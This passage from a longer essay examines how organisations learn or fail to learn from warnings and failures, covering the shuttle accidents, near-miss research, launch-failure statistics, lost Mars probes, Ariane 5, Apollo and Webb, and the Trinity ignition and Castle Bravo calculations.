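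Feynman also objected to officials treating the damage as evidence of safety. They said the rings had a safety factor of three, because erosion had gone only a third as deep as it would need to for a ring to fail. He compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers had not meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that they do not understand the bridge, and nobody can predict how deep the next crack will go.

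He found the same drift in the main engines. NASA's original rule required engineers to test two samples for twice as long as they would let an engine run. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which they had found the earliest cracks. They then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, which let them treat the cracks as a maintenance problem. The shuttle's software was an exception. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious, even though it had harmed nobody.

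Around the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA's analysts used what they had learned since to estimate the risk on earlier flights. They put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight, about 1 in 10 for Challenger's last and about 1 in 90 for the final ones. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and the large reductions came after the two accidents. If these figures are right, NASA was fairly lucky to complete 24 flights before losing Challenger. Knowing which parts had failed may have raised the analysts' estimates for the early flights. Even so, the figures do not show the steady improvement that iteration is supposed to bring. NASA was not removing the faults that the flights revealed.

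### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules in their decisions about the O-rings, and that this was how the danger had grown. She called the process normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from it. She had expected to find managers breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

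NASA's rules allowed waivers if engineers wrote down a justification. Each justification started from the damage already seen, so slightly worse damage needed only a small addition to the previous argument. The warnings were also mixed, since some flights came back with no damage. Engineers who had approved the last flight would have needed a reason to refuse the next one, and damage that was the same or slightly worse seemed a weak reason.

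This differs from ordinary rule-breaking and needs a different remedy. The workers who removed the door plug at Boeing's factory did not make the required record, and an inspector who compared their work with the rules could have caught the mistake. A similar check at NASA would have found the O-ring paperwork largely in order, with the tests described and the waivers signed, because the problem was in what the organisation had come to accept as a good argument.

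Vaughan's explanation fits the waivers better than the failure to report them. NASA required Marshall to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and Marshall apparently did not. The commission put more weight on such failures of communication. But better communication might not have been enough. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage and said it was safe to continue flying, and flights continued.

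### Experiments on near misses

If Vaughan is right, people should find it hard to see a lucky escape as a warning even when no boss is pressing them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this with business students, NASA staff and space contractor employees. Participants read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the ending varied. In one, the mission succeeded without a problem. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost.

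Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and both more favourably than the unlucky one, who lost the craft. Yet the lucky and unlucky managers had made exactly the same mistakes, and their outcomes differed only because of the position of the sun.

In a second experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a rover on Mars when bad weather threatened. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks. The researchers' explanation is that a near miss makes people feel safer even when the calculated risk has not changed.

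Participants only read a short story about a manager, which is very different from running a launch with a crew's lives at stake. The effect also depends on how people see the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used cases such as hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People became complacent when they saw the event as a disaster that had not happened, and more careful when it reminded them how close the disaster had come. There is also some evidence from real projects. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. This is a correlation, and leaders may have emphasised safety more when staff were already worried.

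### Foam strikes before Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The tank shed debris on the first flight, after which workers had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of its report, says that foam may have come off on every mission. A wedge of foam called the left bipod ramp, near the tank's front attachment to the orbiter, had come off in whole or part on 10 percent of the flights with usable pictures. As with the O-rings, NASA did not fully understand why, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

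NASA came to see foam strikes as repair work to finish before the next launch, a "turnaround" problem in the words of the board's report (CAIB). Feynman had criticised managers for relabelling cracked turbine blades in the same way.

The closest call came from another kind of debris. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, material from a booster's nose hit Atlantis and damaged its tiles in more than 700 places. One tile came off, but a metal plate for an antenna happened to lie underneath and kept the heat from burning through.

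In October 2002, two missions before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp came off and hit the left booster, leaving a dent about four inches wide and three inches deep. Managers assigned the tank project to find the cause, but did not classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before flying again. They approved the next launch, arguing that the tank had not changed and that no foam strike had yet endangered a crew. The deadline for finding the cause slipped until after Columbia's launch.

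### The refused images

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. A little over a minute later, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), nobody noticed until a routine review of launch photographs the next day. The photographs did not show what the foam had done to the wing.

Engineers tried three times to get the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, heard about one inquiry and asked who needed the pictures. She found nobody with a formal requirement, and the inquiry was dropped on 22 January. The engineers studying the strike had sent their request through their own department, and she did not trace it back to them. They then learned they had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which was hard without seeing the damage. Like Lund in 1986, they had to prove that the shuttle was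 unsafe.

So the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. It was based on tests with pieces of foam no larger than about 3 cubic inches, and they estimated that this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted that the foam could go right through the tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage, but that pattern came from tests with small pieces and might not hold for one 400 times larger. The briefing to managers gave little sense of how uncertain the analysis was.

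During the flight, Ham looked up NASA's argument for flying the shuttle again after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an email. She also thought little could be done for the crew if the damage was serious. The board later asked NASA whether the crew could have been saved, and NASA found that a rescue by Atlantis, already in preparation for its own mission, would have been very risky but possibly feasible.

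Columbia broke up on 1 February after hot gas entered through a hole in the front edge of the left wing. That July, investigators ran a test that NASA could have run at any time in the previous twenty years. They fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a wing panel at about 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

### Why the reforms did not last

After Challenger, NASA stopped flying for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint with a third O-ring and heaters, and no booster joint caused a loss in the remaining 110 flights. NASA also set up a safety office at headquarters that reported directly to the agency's head. But the more general lesson was not to fly with damage it could not explain, and NASA did not apply that lesson to the foam.

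The safety office was less independent than its position suggested. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. By 2003 safety staff attended the meetings, but CAIB found that they had not spoken up. Much of the money for safety work at NASA's centres came from the programmes that the staff were supposed to check, and headquarters had little engineering capacity of its own to challenge a programme's analysis.

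The shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power during the 1990s, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. NASA lost experienced people, including many who remembered the 1986 Challenger accident, through early retirement and the transfer of work to a contractor. Managers were also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Treating foam as a danger to the crew would have stopped flights and made that date impossible to meet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore held the White House and Congress partly responsible.

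These pressures better explain why the reforms weakened than why NASA accepted foam strikes. NASA had been flying with foam strikes since 1981, long before the cuts, and it continued to do so in 1988, when the reforms were new and Challenger was still a fresh memory.

### How much was inherent risk?

A defender of NASA could say that this reads too much into two accidents. The shuttle never flew often enough to stop being experimental, and for most of its life the crew had no way to escape during launch. Shuttles were lost on two of 135 flights, or 1.5 percent. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was about a 39 percent chance of losing two or more. The number of accidents is therefore no evidence that NASA's management made the shuttle more dangerous than its engineers estimated.

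NASA already knew about the problem that caused each accident, which is not surprising either. In 2003 the shuttle had more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had signed waivers for over 3,000 of them. Whichever part failed, investigators would probably have found that NASA had signed a waiver accepting the risk. Many of those parts never failed, and people remember the warnings about O-rings and foam partly because those warnings came true.

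But a waiver for a part that has always worked is different from a waiver for one that has repeatedly failed to meet its design requirements, as both the O-rings and the foam had. In both cases NASA had practical ways to lower the risk. In 1986 it could have waited for a warmer day. It could have tested foam against a wing panel at any time, or asked for the photographs in 2003. The board, in a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, thought it unlikely that Columbia's loss was "a random event". The evidence supports the view that the shuttle's inherent risk was high and that NASA's handling of warnings raised it, though two accidents are too few to show by how much.

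The foam problem was also hard to fix once NASA took it seriously. According to btw.media, an independent group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted carried out before the next flight. On that flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off another part of the tank. It did not damage the orbiter, and the crew had a new camera boom for checking the heat shield. NASA still stopped flights for almost a year and removed the section of foam that had failed. The shuttle then flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

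## Rockets that fly again and probes that cannot be repaired

After each shuttle accident, NASA could collect wreckage, change the design and fly the remaining orbiters. Other spaceflight projects get many more chances, or only one. A company testing uncrewed rockets can lose several in a year and build more. Once a probe leaves for Mars, its builders cannot replace a bad valve, however well they understand the problem.

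### Do launch organisations learn from failure?

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked whether organisations get better at launching rockets because of their successes or their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an event, to predict each launch's outcome from the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference.

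Madsen and Desai also let old experience count for less and estimated how quickly it faded. After a year, organisations still had 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, 56 percent of the first would remain after five years and less than half a percent of the second. (These are estimates of how past launches affect later ones. Nobody tested what the engineers remembered.)

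Madsen and Desai's explanation is that people investigate a failure, record its causes and assign responsibility for it, which preserves the lesson. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of foam striking the space shuttle. The strikes prompted little investigation until the loss of Columbia, which led to 29 recommendations. Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones.

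An organisation can only learn from a failed launch if it can afford another. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008, when the company had almost run out of money. If the fourth launch had also failed, SpaceX might have closed. Organisations that have failed many times are therefore partly those whose backers kept paying, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

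### How a regression can find learning in random data

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, raised a more basic objection. Many studies predict each result from running totals of past successes and past failures, and this method can appear to show learning where there is none.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a rocket fails on exactly every fourth flight and never improves.

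| Flight | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |

The straight-line equation that best fits these results is

chance of failure = −0.2 + 0.3 × (earlier successes) − 0.9 × (earlier failures).

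The rocket is exactly as unreliable as it was at the start, but each earlier failure appears to cut the chance of another by 90 percentage points, and each success appears to raise it by 30. Between one failure and the next, successes accumulate while the number of failures stays the same, so each failure comes when the success total is high for that number of failures. The equation then has to give past failures a negative effect to bring the predicted chance of failure back down for the next run.

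Failures at random intervals produce a weaker version of the same effect. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. In their example, each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant by the usual test. That test is unreliable here because it is valid only if the effects of chance events fade, and a running total keeps them permanently. When Bennett and Snyder repeated the simulation many times, they found a significant effect in about half of the runs, although the test is supposed to give one in only 5 percent.

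Bennett and Snyder then tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The results suggested that hospitals had learned a great deal from such deaths. But when they assigned the deaths to patients at random, the method showed about twice as much "learning" as in the real data.

They instead compared each operation only with the few before it. Across more than 111,000 transplants, a death within a day was followed by a higher risk at the same hospital's next operation, about 1.8 percent instead of 1.1, though with a wide margin of error. Deaths further back made no clear difference. These results give no evidence that hospitals learned from deaths, but the test could detect only quick learning. After a rocket failure, engineers often spend months investigating before the next launch. A transplant patient may also die because he was very ill, leaving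 no mistake to learn from.

Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used the doubtful method, but they did not rerun it, and they say that differences between studies may reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai discounted older experience, which should help with the significance test. But the bias favors their main finding, and the 89 and 34 percent figures come from the same model, so these numbers are weak evidence. Bennett and Snyder also cite a study by Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino, which found that heart surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures, the opposite of what the bias alone would have produced.

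Owners who lose a rocket have to look for the cause, but they often don't look after a successful flight with the same fault. The histories of the O-rings and the foam support this weaker claim, which doesn't depend on any regression.

### Starship

SpaceX is developing Starship, a very large rocket whose two stages are both meant to be reusable, and has relied on test flights more than any other rocket developer. Starship flew eleven times without a crew between April 2023 and October 2025.

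| Flights | Period | What happened to the upper stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | April 2023 to March 2024 | Lost each time, but later in the flight each time |
| 4–6 | June to November 2024 | Survived re-entry and came down under control at sea |
| 7–9 | January to May 2025 | New version, lost each time |
| 10–11 | August to October 2025 | Came down under control at sea |

The first six flights seem to show iteration working very well. Cameras and sensors transmitted almost until the end of each flight, so engineers usually had good evidence of what had gone wrong. On the fifth flight, SpaceX caught the returning booster with the arms of its launch tower on the first attempt.

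Then SpaceX introduced a redesigned upper stage and lost three in a row. It attributed the first loss to a leak and a fire, probably caused by vibration several times stronger than in its ground tests. The second failed at almost the same point in its flight, but SpaceX traced that loss to an engine fault. As with Waymo's software releases, the old version's record did not automatically apply to the new one.

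These failures killed nobody and SpaceX could afford them. But some of the burden fell on other people, which is the problem Short raised in objecting to Wildavsky. The first launch broke up the concrete under the pad and threw pieces across the surrounding area. Debris from the seventh flight fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert or wait.

So far, the flights also provide little evidence of whether the rocket is safe enough to carry people. Even eleven perfect flights would have ruled out only loss rates above about 24 percent.

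### Viking 1

Operators can correct some faults in a distant probe by sending it new software, but NASA lost its Viking 1 lander while trying to do this.

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission of 90 days, and six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data. By then three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes how specialists recommended draining the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. On 19 November 1982 a station in Australia transmitted the new instructions, and the signal that controllers expected in return never came. (NASA elsewhere gives the date as 11 November.)

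The new instructions had overwritten the data the lander used to point its main antenna at Earth. One of its two receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so no one could send a correction.

In January 1982, to prepare for a loss of contact, engineers had programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if about two months passed without a command from Earth. This guarded against the failure of the last receiver, but the lander would still transmit through the same antenna. A problem with the antenna could therefore disable both the normal system and its backup, as a problem with the shared power supply could in the reactor example.

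Engineers tried for four months to reach Viking Lander 1. They used an old simulation to work out where the antenna might be pointing, transmitted at high power, and wrote new software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. Mudgway dates the end of the mission to March 1983. JPL, which ran the mission, said in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it would still listen for the lander's automatic transmission on 5 May, but nobody regained contact.

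The update was defensible, because battery failure had already ended the second lander's work in 1980, and doing nothing might have ended Viking 1's as well. But the mission had less support than at the start. When a battery charger on Viking 2 failed to respond on the way to Mars in 1975, specialists studied the fault on a test lander in Denver, according to Solar Views. By 1980 fewer than 30 people worked on Viking's flight operations and data, and the computers that had once sent its commands automatically were gone. Checking the new instructions against a map of the lander's memory could have caught the mistake before they were sent.

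### Mars Observer

Mars Observer failed before it reached Mars orbit. On 21 August 1993, after an eleven-month flight, it began to pressurise its fuel tanks for the engine firing due three days later. Controllers had programmed it to switch off its transmitter for 14 minutes in case the shock from the small explosive charges that opened the valves damaged the transmitter's tubes, and they never regained contact.

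Because of the precaution, nobody had any data from the moment of failure. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) considered 59 possible failures and ruled out those that could not have silenced the spacecraft so quickly and permanently. It thought the failure most likely began with a slow leak.

Mars Observer carried a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite when they touch. Helium flowing through shared pipes was meant to push both towards the engine, and one-way valves were supposed to keep the oxidizer out of those pipes. Leak tests the board requested on identical valves suggested that, over eleven months, one or two grams of oxidizer could have seeped past valves that were working normally and condensed in the cold pipes beyond. When the helium started to flow, it would have swept this oxidizer into the fuel line. The board calculated that burning less than a tenth of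 a gram could melt a centimetre of the thin titanium pipe. Helium escaping from a burst pipe would then have set the spacecraft spinning too fast to communicate.

The board said it had not proved this. In most experiments the two liquids mixed without a pressure surge, although one test with four grams of oxidizer produced a violent one. The board also could not rule out a stuck pressure regulator, a valve charge that shot loose, or a short circuit.

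The plumbing design came from satellites in Earth orbit, whose pipes stay warm. NASA's managers had also planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. According to AIP, they changed this in February 1992, after reports that pressurising early had caused trouble on other spacecraft. The Los Angeles Times (1994) adds that the team did not expect to need full pressure before Mars. The managers were following the learning loop by acting on other people's failures. If the board was right, their change exposed valves meant to cope with five days of leakage to eleven months of it. Applying a lesson from one spacecraft to another can be dangerous unless someone checks what else the change affects.

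The project had started as a cheap adaptation of a proven satellite, and the first of a series. NASA then cancelled the later missions and modified this one so heavily that the satellite's record no longer applied to many of its systems. Its cost doubled. The board concluded that the project had relied too much on "heritage", the engineers' word for a design's past use. Even the unchanged parts needed new tests, because they had not been designed to spend three years in interplanetary space.

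NASA could not recover the spacecraft, but it flew copies of most of the instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997. The agency also published a design lesson, *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996). NASA's chance to learn from the loss and try again limits the comparison with a critical try, though *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses both Mars losses as analogies for advanced AI.

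### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. An inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to navigation software that had worked well on the Ariane 4.

One step in the software converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. On an Ariane 4 the number stayed below that limit. But the Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the navigation unit shut down. Its backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran identical software. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it tore apart.

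The calculation aligned the navigation unit before lift-off and was not needed in flight. On the Ariane 4, engineers had let it keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had considered what would happen if a number grew too large, and protected four of the seven numbers that might. They left the other three unprotected to save computing power because they believed, correctly for the Ariane 4, that those numbers could not reach the limit.

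Additional successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none would have produced a number large enough to trigger it. The rule of three does not help either, because this flight differed from the earlier ones by producing such a number.

### First attempts that worked

Some projects with just as little room for error have succeeded on the first attempt. In July 1969 Apollo 11 put two people on the Moon and brought them home, although nobody had landed there before.

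By then NASA had rehearsed most of the journey in stages. Five robotic Surveyor probes had landed safely, which settled the worry that the surface might not bear a spacecraft's weight. Apollo 8 took a crew into lunar orbit in December 1968, and Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit the following March. In May, Apollo 10's crew flew the lander to within about nine miles of the surface and came back. The main steps that no crew had tried were the final descent, the landing and the launch from the Moon.

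NASA rehearsed the Apollo 11 landing in simulators. Less than two weeks before the launch, trainers triggered a computer alarm that the flight controllers did not recognise, and the controllers called off a simulated landing that could have continued. Their flight director then made them write down the right response to every alarm. During the real descent, the overloaded computer raised similar alarms. The computer's designers had made it drop less important work and keep steering, so the landing could go on, and with the responses written down, the controllers knew this within seconds.

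For most of the descent, the crew could also have given up and flown back to orbit, so a failed landing did not have to be fatal. The engine for leaving the Moon had no backup. Its designers kept it simple, using propellants that ignited on contact and gas pressure instead of pumps to feed them into the engine.

The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA launched in December 2021, had to unfold itself on the way to a position about a million miles from Earth. The failure of any one of 344 parts or steps, most of them involved in the unfolding, could have ended or badly damaged the mission. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all would work would have been about 71 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it would have been about 97 percent.

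Engineers repeatedly unfolded Webb's sunshield on the ground, tore it in places and changed how they handled it. They also cooled the mirrors and instruments in a vacuum chamber to near their working temperature. In March 2018 NASA brought in an outside review board under Thomas Young, who had led a similar team after the agency lost several Mars probes in 1999. Young had told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* that a navigation error sent one of those probes into the Martian atmosphere. During the Webb board's review, some fasteners on the sunshield's cover came loose in a test that simulated launch noise. The board urged NASA to look for other mistakes that its tests might have missed.

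Webb's design also allowed for corrections after launch. Controllers unfolded the telescope over about two weeks and could pause when a reading looked odd, and they could adjust each of the mirror's 18 segments from Earth. All this took money and time. Webb cost about ten billion dollars and launched some 14 years after an early target date. Its rocket, an Ariane 5, was of a type that had already flown more than a hundred times.

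This section includes both projects because they succeeded, but a project can succeed once even when the risk of failure is large. Neil Armstrong later said he had put the chance of landing on that first attempt at about even. A fire during one of the rehearsals, a ground test in January 1967, killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1.

### When a ground test is good enough

After the first Ariane 5 was lost, investigators ran its navigation software on the ground with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way. Engineers had used a simulated navigation unit in their full rehearsals before the launch, partly because the real one had already passed its own tests. The leak tests on Mars Observer's valves took days, and engineers could have done them before its launch in 1992. In both cases engineers could have run a revealing test, but nobody had realized that it needed to reproduce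 Ariane 5's flight path or the length of Mars Observer's cruise.

Engineers can more easily identify the tests a spacecraft needed after it has failed. Even then, Mars Observer's investigators had to consider 59 possible failures, although they knew almost to the minute when the spacecraft went silent. Before launch the list would have been far longer, and no project can test every possibility. Apollo and Webb had the money to test an unusually large share of them. Their engineers also understood most of the physics, so they had a fair idea of which conditions mattered.

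A ground test predicts performance in flight well when engineers know what causes a failure and can reproduce that cause at full strength in the equipment that will fly. Cold is fairly easy to reproduce, and Webb's vacuum chamber did it well. Weightlessness is harder, so engineers had to support parts of the telescope during the unfolding tests to offset their weight. Engineers can extrapolate from a short test to a longer period if the process is steady enough, as the investigators assumed for the leaking valves. Vibration is harder to reproduce because a rocket stage may shake differently on a test stand than in flight, as SpaceX found.

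The test equipment can also be wrong. Engineers shaped the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror using a very precise but incorrectly assembled optical instrument. Two less precise instruments showed the error before the launch in 1990, but the engineers trusted the more precise one. Astronauts were able to visit Hubble and fitted corrective optics in 1993. Nobody could have done the same for Webb, whose engineers checked its mirrors by more than one method.

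## The first nuclear explosions: calculation without a trial

Before the first nuclear explosion, some physicists asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not test this on a small scale, and if the atmosphere did catch fire, nobody would be left to try again. They relied on calculations instead, and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, physicists from the same laboratory badly miscalculated the size of another explosion.

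### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley of scientists working towards an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A hot enough explosion might start them fusing, and the energy might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, as saying that he disbelieved it "from the first minute". Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

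Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Bethe estimated the first bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his conclusion rested on theory when the laboratory exploded the bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the flash lasted much longer than he had expected, and that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

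Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report the following year. The reaction can spread only if a region of hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so the report compares the gain with the loss. Fusion gives energy to fast-moving nuclei, which share it with the surrounding electrons. The electrons then give off X-rays, most of which escape because air is transparent to them.

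When the three physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value. For example, they assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic likely one, and that none of this energy escaped before heating the air. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), the losses were about a thousand times the gains at 11 billion degrees. The ratio shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 just above 100 billion degrees. An error of 60 percent in the fusion rate would have wiped out that margin. But bombs heat the air to millions of degrees, or at most tens of millions, far below the temperatures at which the margin was narrow. The report also described a further loss that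 would increase as the fireball grew, because X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

Time's *The Work of Many Men* gives Teller's later account, in which Konopinski had proved that such a reaction "could not spread under any circumstances". The 1946 report was more cautious, leaving open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in a less simple way than the one it analysed. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread enough radioactive material to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

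Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. One of them, Alexander Zucker, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the measurements were wanted. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the ocean contains and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

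According to a popular story, the scientists put the chance of ignition at just under three in a million. Yiu traces the story to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had been any higher. Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

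### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the relevant theory but had left out of their model a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

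The wind carried radioactive fallout over inhabited islands to the east. On Rongelap, people suffered vomiting, skin burns and hair loss, and American forces did not evacuate them for about two days. Many who were children at the time later developed thyroid tumours. The islanders returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the island was still contaminated. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. A correct prediction might have led the organisers to clear a larger area, although the wind would still have mattered.

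Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate, so an omission could easily make their figure too low, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only an upper limit on the energy gained and could exaggerate every uncertain number. This protected them against errors in the reactions they had considered, but not against a reaction they had missed. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis missed the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the amount of this carbon in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition.

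The laboratory could also add the missing reaction to its calculations before the next test. If the ignition calculation had wrongly predicted no ignition, nobody would have survived to correct it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues ask what people should believe when a report says that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The report can give only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

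P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, so the reader gives that one chance in a thousand as well. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The chance of catastrophe is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's figure would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Replacing one in a billion with that number in the example would lower the total by about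 0.1 percent.

The same applies to Bethe's "simply impossible". A proof of impossibility makes P(X | A) zero but leaves the second term as it was.

The answer is very sensitive to the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. With the other numbers unchanged, it affects the total like this:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
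|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

In the last row, allowing for a possible flaw only doubles the report's figure. Someone who already thinks the catastrophe very improbable, for reasons independent of the report, can therefore accept the formula and remain fairly calm.

One objection is that a mistake could just as well have made the report's figure too high. Ord and colleagues answer that when a figure is as low as one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that the argument might imply that we should never do anything, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

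### How often are arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues start from retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments contain serious flaws. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

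Ord and colleagues also looked at simple arithmetic in hospitals, where mistakes can kill. Staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 percent of the time. People who assess catastrophic risks probably calculate more carefully and have longer to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable. They think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of an error in each simple calculation.

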